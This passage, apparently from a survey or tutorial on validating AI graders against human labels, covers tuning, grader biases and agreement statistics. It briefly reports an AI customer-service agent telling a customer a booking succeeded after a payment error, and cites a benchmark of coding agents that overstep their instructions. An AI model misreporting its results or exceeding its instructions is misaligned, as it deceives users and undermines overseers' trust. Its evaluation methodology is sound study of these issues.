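| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell by more than a third on the new texts. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the revisions suited quirks of the 540 texts rather than the task. Harder texts are an unlikely explanation, since the other graders did about as well as before. Those graders weren't used in the tuning, so their steady results don't show that they wouldn't have overfitted if they had been used. With only 108 new texts, chance may also have contributed to the size of the fall.

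The choice of model mattered more than the tuning, because DeepSeek had the lowest agreement of the five even on the texts used to tune its prompt. The choice would also have changed the conclusion of the study, which tested whether models are less faithful to facts that they have reason to think false. The penalty for false facts was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the grader and 0.049 with Kimi K3. The shop should try several models on its tuning replies before it spends days refining a prompt for one of them.

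### Automatic tuning

A prompt optimiser can take over the revision. Quinn and colleagues' RubricForge uses one to evolve the text of a rubric from the grader's errors, while the model stays the same. They used transcripts of AI agents handling customer-service tasks. The reference labels were outcomes, such as whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the right state, rather than human ratings. A transcript could therefore look successful but be labelled a failure. In one, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

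The search used 85 transcripts to revise the rubric and 26 to choose among versions. Agreement on those 26 rose from 17 to 20. The final rubric had five criteria about visible evidence, such as whether the agent had verified the order. On 62 new transcripts, RubricForge wrongly passed 6 of the 52 failures, compared with 9 for the general rubric it started from. This is a reduction of three transcripts, or a third, although the paper's abstract describes it as roughly half. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance.

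Neither version was a good grader. Both recognised only 2 of the 10 successes, and a rule that failed every transcript would have been right 84% of the time. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method could work with a strong one. The result suggests that tuning on labels can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, but three transcripts are too few to establish that.

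In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether automatic tuning lasts. They gave graders streams of 500 online-shopping chatbot replies with human ratings, and retuned the prompts up to six times along the way. They tried five methods, alone and in combination. No method was best for both grader models, and some expensive combinations did worse than cheap ones.

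They then abruptly changed the mix of human scores partway through the stream. In one set of streams, GPT-5.4-nano with a method that rewrites only the rubric had 54% less error than the untuned prompt before the change, 8% more immediately afterwards, and 32% less by the end, after further retuning. These figures are medians of three streams, and the tuner received perfect feedback immediately, which a real shop wouldn't have. Still, the shop should expect trouble if it tunes its grader in a quiet month and then uses it on the complaints that follow Christmas. A fresh sample of human labels then would show whether the grader needs retuning.

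### Training the model itself

The remaining ways to fit a single grader need access to the model's internals. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of extra lists placed before the text, which training adjusts until the model tends to give the ratings that people gave. Janusko and colleagues used 32 such lists. In symbols, training changes *P*, the numbers in those lists, to minimise

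−log *p*(human rating | *P*, rubric, reply)

over the labelled replies, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The result is small and easy to store, but nobody can read it as they can read a rubric.

The researchers trained four open models on 9,615 chatbot replies and tested them on 1,941 others. Agreement with people rose for all four models on all three criteria (bias, toxicity and personalisation). The best, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, agreed with people more closely on every criterion than two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison somewhat favours the trained models, because OpenAI's models were given only a short rubric and no labels, and because the researchers report the better of two training set-ups for each model, chosen by its results on the test replies. Some gains were large because the untrained models had graded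 so badly, with one giving nearly every reply a 1 or 2.

The soft prompts for toxicity also improved all four models on a different dataset of short texts, where the best model reached an alpha of 0.62. So the training had captured something about toxicity beyond the patterns of one dataset, although two small models still agreed only modestly with people. The shop has about one-fiftieth as many labels, so it probably can't use this method yet.

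Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Girrbach and colleagues found that models fine-tuned as judges did no better than general models at picking the preferred response. One of them, Prometheus, could no longer follow instructions to answer in a different format. A fine-tuned grader may also need retraining whenever the shop changes a definition, whereas a prompt only has to be edited.

### Panels of graders

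Several graders can vote on each reply. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of replies and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of four older open models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. On 266 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, the panel matched them 57% of the time, compared with 42% for always giving the most common verdict. Changing the panel's members altered 18.5% of its outcomes. A panel can reduce the influence of one model's quirks, but the choice of members needs checking against human labels, just as the choice of a single grader does.

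### Position bias

A grader can agree with people fairly well and still be biased by something irrelevant, such as the order of the two replies it is comparing. The model reads both replies as one sequence of text, so its verdict may change if they are swapped.

The panel in *Who Judges Matters* reversed its verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the replies swapped places, and Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8%. The order must have affected the choice, because random variation alone can't explain figures above 50%. If a grader prefers a given reply with probability *p* whatever the order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.5.

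Newer graders usually show much less position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that the share of wins for the reply shown first differed from one-half by 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 graders. Soumik showed five graders two identical replies and found almost no preference for either position.

The usual check, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to swap the order of the two answers and count the verdict as a tie if it changes. In Soumik's experiment, this raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. But on 200 pairs where one answer was clearly better, it lowered agreement for all five graders by 1.5 to 11 points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Swapping is therefore a good way to detect the bias but not always a good way to correct it. The shop's graders judge one reply at a time, so they have no pair to swap, but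 the shop could reorder the examples in the prompt to see whether any verdicts change.

### Length and formatting

Early graders often preferred longer answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) collects two explanations. Models that learn from human preferences can learn the shortcut of scoring longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. Longer answers also tend to contain more information, so some of the preference may be justified.

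Norman and colleagues found that this bias has nearly vanished. Across their 21 graders, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, whereas work from 2023 had reported strong effects. But Soumik tested five of the same models and found a clear length preference in three. Each test pair contained an answer and a version padded to about 2.8 times its length without new facts. The length scores below are the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter. The markdown scores are calculated the same way, comparing text with headings, bullet points and bold type against plain text with the same content.

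| Grader | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The two results probably differ because they come from different kinds of answer pairs. In ordinary comparisons the answers differ in many ways, and length may have little effect on the verdict. When both answers have the same content, even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which may also have led the two Gemini graders to favour the padded answers. It is no longer safe to assume that every grader has a strong length bias, or that none does, and none of these five models is recent.

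The preference for markdown was larger in absolute value for four of the five graders, though Llama was nearly an exception at +0.40 against +0.44. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A shop whose assistant sometimes uses bullet points can strip the formatting before grading, unless it wants to judge formatting.

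Checking for length bias takes more care when length is one of the criteria, because the needless-length grader should fail padded replies. For blame, the shop can take the tuning replies that the agents failed and compare the average length of those the grader also failed with those it passed. If the ones it passed are much longer, the grader may be favoring longer replies. The comparison is weak with only seven such replies, so the shop also adds harmless sentences to 20 replies and checks whether any blame verdict changes.

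### Preference for its own family

A grader may also favour text from its own model family (models from the same maker or line). To measure this, Awuni and colleagues collected each family's answers to 194 prompts. Each of their four graders compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total.

The obvious calculation is to compare a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased (+0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004). But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so the measure mixes bias with quality. The researchers instead kept the answers fixed and compared the graders:

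bias for family *f* = support from *f*'s own grader − average support from the other graders

Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen grader and 0.544 from the others, a difference of 0.076. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi grader and 0.421 from the others, also a difference of 0.076. The difference averaged 0.067 across all four families.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, the graders gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability in their own family's text as in other text. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the own-family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove predictability causes the preference, because both could follow from some other feature of the text.

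Other work suggests that the bias varies a great deal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured others' and 3 had almost no preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of the apparent bias is error, since a model that can't solve a problem may answer it wrongly and then fail to detect the error when grading. Allowing for this removed nearly all the measured self-preference on one set of mathematics problems, but a clear preference remained on a multiple-choice test.

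*CAREBench (2026)*, a test of child safety, found that three more recent models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were, taken together, modestly more lenient toward responses from their own model families. It adjusted for differences in how strict the graders were and how good each model's responses were. The shop can't make those adjustments with only one assistant, because a grader that passes too many of its replies might be just as lenient with any model's. To tell the difference, the shop would need a second model's replies to the same customers, human labels for both sets, and graders from both models' families.

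It's easier to avoid the problem by using a grader from another maker. *CoEval (2026)*, a system for ranking models, can leave out any grader from the same maker as the model being scored. Leaving these graders out moved scores by at most 0.016 and changed no rankings, so the bias may not matter much when the graders already come from several makers. The shop tries models from three makers on its tuning replies. The one from its assistant's own maker agrees with the agents no more than the best of the others does, so the shop drops it. The shop then freezes the three prompts and runs them once on the 80 held-out replies.

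## Measuring agreement between grader and human labels

Here, "the grader" means the shop's three graders combined, so a reply fails if any of them fails it. On the 80 held-out replies, the grader catches 11 of the 16 that the agents failed and wrongly fails 3 of the 64 that the agents passed. These counts are small, so the shop also runs the frozen graders on the 120 replies it used to build them. Those 120 aren't a fair test, but the error rates are almost the same, so the totals for all 200 are good enough to show how the usual measures work.

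| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents failed it | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Agents passed it | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

### What each number hides

Accuracy is the share of replies on which the grader matches the label, here (28 + 152) / 200, or 90%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passes every reply would be 80% accurate without finding any of the rude ones. The table compares both graders with a third, stricter one.

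| Measure | Shop's grader | Stricter grader | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Sensitivity (share of the 40 fails it catches) | 70% | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity (share of the 160 passes it passes) | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Precision (share of its fails that people also failed) | 78% | 68% | Undefined |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0 |

The stricter grader catches ten more rude replies and raises ten more false alarms, so its accuracy is the same. If a person reads every reply the grader fails, the extra false alarms take a few minutes to check, and the stricter grader is clearly better. The choice is harder if the shop blocks failed replies automatically.

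A grader that passes every reply agrees with the agents 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0 because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa doesn't show whether a grader's errors are mostly misses or false alarms, however. If the agents' and grader's labels in the first table were swapped, there would be 8 misses and 12 false alarms instead of 12 and 8, but accuracy and kappa would stay the same. The overall failure rate can mislead too. The grader fails 18% of replies and the agents failed 20%, but these rates are close only because the misses and false alarms partly cancel out.

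Kappa drops when failures are rare, as it does for the agents' agreement with each other. If only 1% of replies were rude, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 95% and a kappa of 0.20.

Some researchers therefore use other coefficients. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 for its human annotators, because kappa can drop sharply when nearly all the labels are the same. But both coefficients can make a useless grader look good. With two labels, PABAK is twice the accuracy minus one, so the grader that passes everything would score 0.60. Its AC1 would be 0.76.

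### The case for balanced accuracy

A developer choosing between graders may want a single number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 82.5% for the shop's grader. Their argument starts from what developers usually do with a grader, which is to compare the failure rates of two models or prompts. If the true failure rate is *x*, the grader will report

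*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).

When the true rate changes by some amount, the reported rate therefore changes by that amount times

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

known as Youden's *J*. For the shop's grader, *J* is 0.65. If a new prompt cut the true failure rate from 20% to 10%, the grader's figure would fall from 18% to 11.5%, a drop of only 6.5 points. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2, so it ranks graders in the same order as *J*, and neither depends on how common failures are.

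Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give an example with 1,000 labelled items, 83 of them violations. Grader A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while grader B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and a higher F1, a popular measure that combines precision and sensitivity but ignores items correctly passed. A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), and the researchers conclude that A is the better grader.

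Graders A and B would detect a small change about equally well. A's reported rate responds more to a real change, but its extra false alarms also make that rate noisier. Dividing each grader's *J* by the standard deviation of its verdicts gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B.

The researchers' simulations include this noise. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, the grader with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But half of the simulated graders were worse than guessing, and few developers would shortlist such graders. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable default for comparing failure rates, but it is a poor choice for a team that pays someone to check every output the grader flags.

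### Five coefficients, one number

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that five well-known coefficients are always identical on pass-or-fail data: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Reporting more than one of them therefore adds no independent evidence.

If fail is 1 and pass is 0, Pearson's correlation for the shop's table is

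(28 × 152 − 12 × 8) / √(40 × 160 × 36 × 164) = 4,160 / 6,147 = 0.68.

For pass/fail labels, Pearson's correlation is also called the phi coefficient or the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's applied to ranks, gives the same value. All the passes share one rank and all the fails share another, so ranking only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which doesn't change Pearson's correlation.

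Kendall's correlation is based on pairs of replies. The people and the grader order a pair the same way when both fail one reply and pass the other, which happens in 28 × 152 pairs. They order it in opposite ways in 12 × 8 pairs. The difference between these two counts is the numerator of the same fraction, and the correction for tied pairs gives the same denominator.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi but a slightly different denominator. Both denominators are averages of the products 40 × 164 and 160 × 36. Phi uses the geometric mean (the square root of one times the other), 6,147, and kappa uses the ordinary average, 6,160. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only if the grader and the people fail the same share of replies. So when agreement is better than chance, a kappa well below phi means the grader and the people have different fail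 rates.

The shop's grader has almost no gap between phi (0.677) and kappa (0.675). A very lenient grader that failed 12 of the 40 rude replies and nothing else would have a larger gap, with a phi of 0.51 and a kappa of 0.41. Comparing fail rates is more direct, and it also shows whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, which the gap doesn't. The lenient grader fails 6% of replies, while the human labels fail 20%.

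Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on model graders, and those that reported several correlations mostly used graded scores, where the coefficients differ. The warning is mainly for teams that do the same with pass-or-fail labels. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting accuracy, kappa, at most one of the five coefficients, and the full table of counts. Collot and colleagues reject kappa because they see no sense in correcting for chance when the true answer is known. Their objection carries less weight for tone, where the "true answer" is the majority view of three agents. A developer who publishes the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

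### When the grader declines to answer

The shop's table has no column for "cannot assess". Suppose the grader had given that answer for 10 of the 12 rude replies it missed, and the shop had left those replies out of the calculation. Sensitivity would rise from 70% to 93%, even though the grader would have caught no more rude replies.

Leaving out abstentions is one of three common ways to handle them. Rao and Callison-Burch apply all three to 100 invented decisions about whether an output met a criterion. The person, the grader or both abstained on 30 of them.

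| Treatment of abstentions | What the result measures | Decisions used | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Agreement when both give a verdict | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count them as "not met" | Agreement if doubt counts against the output | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third answer | Agreement on the verdict and on what can't be judged | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

None of these is wrong, but readers need to know which one a team used to compare its results with anyone else's. Because a person judges the replies that the grader declines, the first suits the shop, as long as it also reports what share of replies the grader judged. A sudden rise in abstentions is worth investigating, since it may be the first sign that the prompt has stopped working or that customers are writing about something new.

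### Each criterion separately

The shop's overall sensitivity of 70% combines three graders that perform very differently.

| Criterion | Replies the agents failed | Of these, the grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming the customer | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| False cheerfulness | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Needless length | 12 | 10 (83%) |

Four replies have two faults each, so there are 44 faults in 40 replies. Pooling all the faults gives a sensitivity of 70%, and averaging the three percentages gives 73%. The shop can't tell from either figure that the blame grader misses half of its cases, which is what it most needs to know before it revises a prompt. A single verdict per reply can also count as correct for the wrong reason, for example when the agents failed a reply for blame and the grader failed it for length.

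Agreement with human labels can vary widely between graders and between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 for one grader to a perfect 1.00 for another.

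In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation, 0.37 on a second, and −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds. The average of 0.30 obscures these differences. The paper attributes the negative values to rarity, since kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when there are almost no violations.

Rarity explains only part of this. It can shrink kappa towards zero but can't make it negative, because kappa has the same sign as Youden's *J*. A negative value means the grader flagged the true violations slightly less often than it flagged everything else. With so few violations, this could easily be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the grader can detect these two kinds. More examples of them would help settle whether it can, which changing the coefficient wouldn't do.

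If people or the grader give every item the same label on a criterion, the correlation is undefined. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting the counts and marking the coefficient "not applicable" rather than dropping the criterion or entering a zero. They also warn that a grader's mistakes on one item often affect several criteria. Anyone who estimates uncertainty by resampling should therefore resample whole replies rather than individual verdicts, or the intervals will be too narrow.

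### Ratings and choices between two answers

The five coefficients stop being identical once a grader can give more than two answers, so the choice of measure matters more.

| Grader's output | Suitable measures | Main trap |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The four counts, sensitivity, specificity and kappa | High accuracy because failures are rare |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha with a distance for ordered ratings | Exact match treats a near miss like a gross error |
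| Score on a continuous scale | Pearson for a straight-line relation, Spearman or Kendall for order, ICC if the level matters | A high correlation can hide a constant gap |
| A better, B better or tie | Agreement and kappa, with and without ties | Dropping ties removes the hardest cases |

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a good example of how to report ratings. It reports the raw agreement between its grader and the combined human label, along with a kappa and its 95% uncertainty interval. It uses quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises errors by the square of their size, for its one ordered score. It also compares each grader's kappa with the kappas for the ten possible pairs of its five human annotators.

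Chance agreement is simpler to work out when graders choose between two answers. If the developer shuffles which answer appears as A and doesn't allow ties, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then about 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures contain the same information.

Ties complicate measuring agreement because they are more common when the models being compared are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for closely matched models. Leaving out ties therefore tends to remove the comparisons that people find hard.

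Counting ties can greatly reduce a grader's measured agreement with people. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, a grader agreed with people on 72.4% of the comparisons in which the person chose a winner. With ties included as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, and kappa was 0.25 to 0.28. The grader gave scores rather than choices, so the researchers had to decide how small a difference between two scores counted as a tie. The three thresholds they tried gave similar results.

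Graders also vary in how often they call ties, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports each grader's tie rate because it affects both raw and chance-corrected agreement. But a grader that calls as many ties as people do may call them on different items. In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench votes, Claude Sonnet 4 called 98 ties and people called 97, yet Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest agreement of the five graders. The step-by-step instruction that raised its agreement also cut its ties to 14.

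Whether a grader is wrong to call a tie depends on the pair. Zhao and colleagues gave graders pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer in each pair displayed citations but lacked a necessary step in its supporting evidence. Two people preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. The researchers then told the graders, in increasingly strict terms, to ignore citations. At the second-strictest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and otherwise called a tie. At the strictest level, intended as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2% of the time.

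These graders picked the correct answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was plainly wrong, so a test with only clear cases would not have revealed the problem. On a different set of pairs with only slight differences between the answers, people also mostly called ties, so the graders' ties were reasonable.

### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest recent study of these measures. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 graders from nine providers on three sets of comparisons, collecting about 541,000 judgements in 118 runs. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

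On MT-Bench, the graders' exact match with human labels ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The table shows six of the 21 graders, with each one's rank by kappa in brackets.

| Grader | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
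| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) | 0.886 (2) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

Eleven of the 21 graders moved by four or more places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B moved furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement means little, because the graders ranked 6th to 17th on MT-Bench all have kappas within 0.031 of each other. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283 while most graders' kappas rose, and small gaps between graders don't explain a drop that large. Llama seems to predict people's preferences fairly well but to be poor at spotting wrong answers. Neither benchmark is a good basis for a shop to choose a tone grader, because JudgeBench tests correctness and the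 preferences in MT-Bench aren't about tone.

Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so that all the graders worked under similar conditions. Several of these models might do better with full reasoning, particularly on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems.

The study also tested whether graders repeat their own verdicts, by running 17 of them three to five times on the same items and calculating Krippendorff's alpha between the runs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias of all 21 graders. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability with position bias, in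 a milder form.

The researchers call this a paradox, but repeated runs detect only randomness. A grader that always chose the first answer would produce identical results on every run.

### Where the gap between 85% and 0.48 comes from

The study's main finding is that exact match overstates agreement on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 points, so a grader with "85% agreement" has a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't fully explain it. With two equally common answers and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common answers, as the paper assumes, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be about 0.78.

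Norman and colleagues followed a convention from the original MT-Bench study and calculated exact match only on comparisons where people had chosen a winner. Their kappa, however, appears to cover all the comparisons, including those people called a tie.

Soumik's results allow a check, because he tested five of the same graders on MT-Bench and kept the ties in both measures.

| Grader | Norman: exact match, no human ties | Norman: kappa | Soumik: agreement with ties | Soumik: kappa |
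|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.447 | 66.0% | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 65.0% | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 65.0% | 0.440 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 63.5% | 0.416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 58.0% | 0.358 |

For four of the five graders, the kappas in the two studies are within 0.03 of each other, while raw agreement is 17 to 19 points lower once ties count. This is what one would expect if Norman's kappas include ties. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4, which called many ties under Soumik's basic prompt.

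A simple calculation gives a kappa close to the reported 0.48. In Soumik's sample, people called a tie in 24% of comparisons. Suppose a grader never calls a tie and is right in 85% of the remaining 76%, which is 65% of all comparisons. By chance it would be right in 38%, so its kappa is (0.65 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.43. A grader that sometimes called a tie correctly would score a little higher, closer to 0.48.

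About 15 of the 37 points between 0.85 and 0.48 therefore come from correcting for chance agreement on the same comparisons, and about 22 come from including ties. RewardBench supports this account. Its pairs always have a winner, so correcting GPT-4o's exact match of 88.3% for chance alone should give a kappa of about 0.77, which is close to the reported 0.745. The original study also supports it. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, and correcting that for a chance level of 33% gives about 0.49.

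Norman and colleagues' advice to report a chance-corrected figure beside any raw percentage is still good. But the gap they found between the two figures mostly shows that graders rarely mark a tie when people do, not that more than a third of a grader's apparent agreement is luck. Missing ties matters a great deal to a team checking whether a new prompt made any noticeable difference, and less to one that only needs to know which of two very different models is better.

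Agreement between people is also lower on this measure. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, people agreed with each other 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 after the same correction for chance. A grader with a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench may therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with each other.

### What a validation report should state

- Who gave the human labels, how the developer combined them, and which items stayed out of the tuning.
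- The type of verdict, and the full table of counts for each criterion as well as for the total.
- Sensitivity and specificity with uncertainty intervals. For all 200 of the shop's replies these are 55% to 82% and 90% to 97%.
- One chance-corrected coefficient, next to the share of items that the people failed and the share that the grader failed.
- How many abstentions, ties and unreadable answers there were from each side, and how the calculation treated them.
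- How often the grader changes its verdict when it sees the same item again and, for pairs, when the two answers swap places.
- The exact model, prompt and date, because a provider can change a hosted model without announcing it.

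## Testing whether a grader can stand in for a human rater

The shop's grader has a kappa of 0.68 with the agents' majority labels, while the agents have a kappa of only 0.51 with each other. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with the combined view of three people and the second measures agreement between single people. They therefore don't show that the grader judges tone better than an experienced support agent, or that it could take an agent's place.

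### Why the majority label flatters the grader

The grader's 20 errors are spread unevenly over the 200 replies.

| Agents' verdicts | Majority label | Replies | Grader's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail it | Fail | 20 | 4 |
| Two fail it, one passes it | Fail | 20 | 8 |
| One fails it, two pass it | Pass | 30 | 4 |
| All three pass it | Pass | 130 | 4 |

For a fairer comparison, the shop can compare the grader's verdict with each agent's verdict separately, which gives 600 comparisons. When the grader's verdict matches the majority on a split reply, it agrees with two agents' verdicts and differs from the third. The grader matches 514 of the 600 verdicts, or 85.7%. Given how often the grader and the agents fail replies, they would agree 68.1% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.857 − 0.681) / (1 − 0.681) = 0.55. The grader's lead over the agents shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04.

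The grader's lead over the agents, 0.68 to 0.51, was mostly an effect of voting. If one agent misreads a reply, the other two outvote them, so the majority label is less noisy than any single agent's verdicts. Any rater, human or model, will match a less noisy label more often. The grader was compared with that majority label, whereas the agents were compared with each other's individual verdicts.

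The other fair option is to compare a person, like the grader, with the average of three agents' verdicts, which is steadier than a single agent's. By the reliability estimate above, a fourth agent's verdicts would correlate with that average at about 0.62, while the grader's correlate with it at 0.68. On either comparison, the grader looks about as good as one more agent. Its lead is too small to establish with 200 replies, especially as the shop used 120 of them to build the grader.

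### Clear items and disputed items

A single figure for the whole dataset can also hide where a grader does badly. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond correlation*, 2024) grouped items by the share of people who chose the most common label, then measured agreement within each group. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people labelled each pair of sentences as support, contradiction or neither. The grader was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

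| Items | Share of dataset | People with each other | Grader with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The grader makes clear mistakes on items that human raters agree on. It seems to match the raters over the whole dataset, but its apparent advantage comes entirely from items they disagree about.

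SummEval's expert ratings gave a similar result. On coherence, Mistral Large's alpha with the experts' median rating was 0.55 on the most disputed summaries, where the experts' alpha with each other was only 0.19. On the unanimous summaries, Mistral Large's alpha was 0.35, partly because the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

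On disputed items, random labels can match people more often than people match each other. If one person passes a reply and another fails it, the two disagree, but a coin flip is certain to match one of them. On the shop's 50 split replies, two agents chosen at random agree a third of the time, while a coin would agree with a randomly chosen agent half the time. The grader matches the majority on 38 of the 50, or 76%, but that figure isn't comparable with the agents' 33%.

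Elangovan and colleagues add that people and models make different kinds of mistakes. Agreement coefficients assume that raters are interchangeable and that their mistakes are mostly random, so that labelling the same items again would expose those mistakes. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, as Qwen 3 8B did with its position bias. When Claude 3 Sonnet labelled MNLI 20 times, the agreement between its runs had an alpha of 0.96.

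People necessarily score 1.00 on clear items because the researchers selected items on which all five raters agreed. A sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. The grader's shortfall on clear items is therefore somewhat exaggerated, as is its lead on disputed items.

### Holding one person out

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, built a better human baseline. They reanalysed three sets of ratings from software engineering:

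- 1,163 summaries of code, each with three ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change. Six people rated how well each message said what had changed and why.
- 124 short pieces of Java code, which nine people rated for readability.

The usual method compares the grader with the median of all the human ratings, then sets the result beside people's agreement with each other. He and colleagues instead take out each person in turn and compare that person's ratings with the median of the rest. If *h*ᵢⱼ is person *j*'s rating of item *i*, the matched human baseline is

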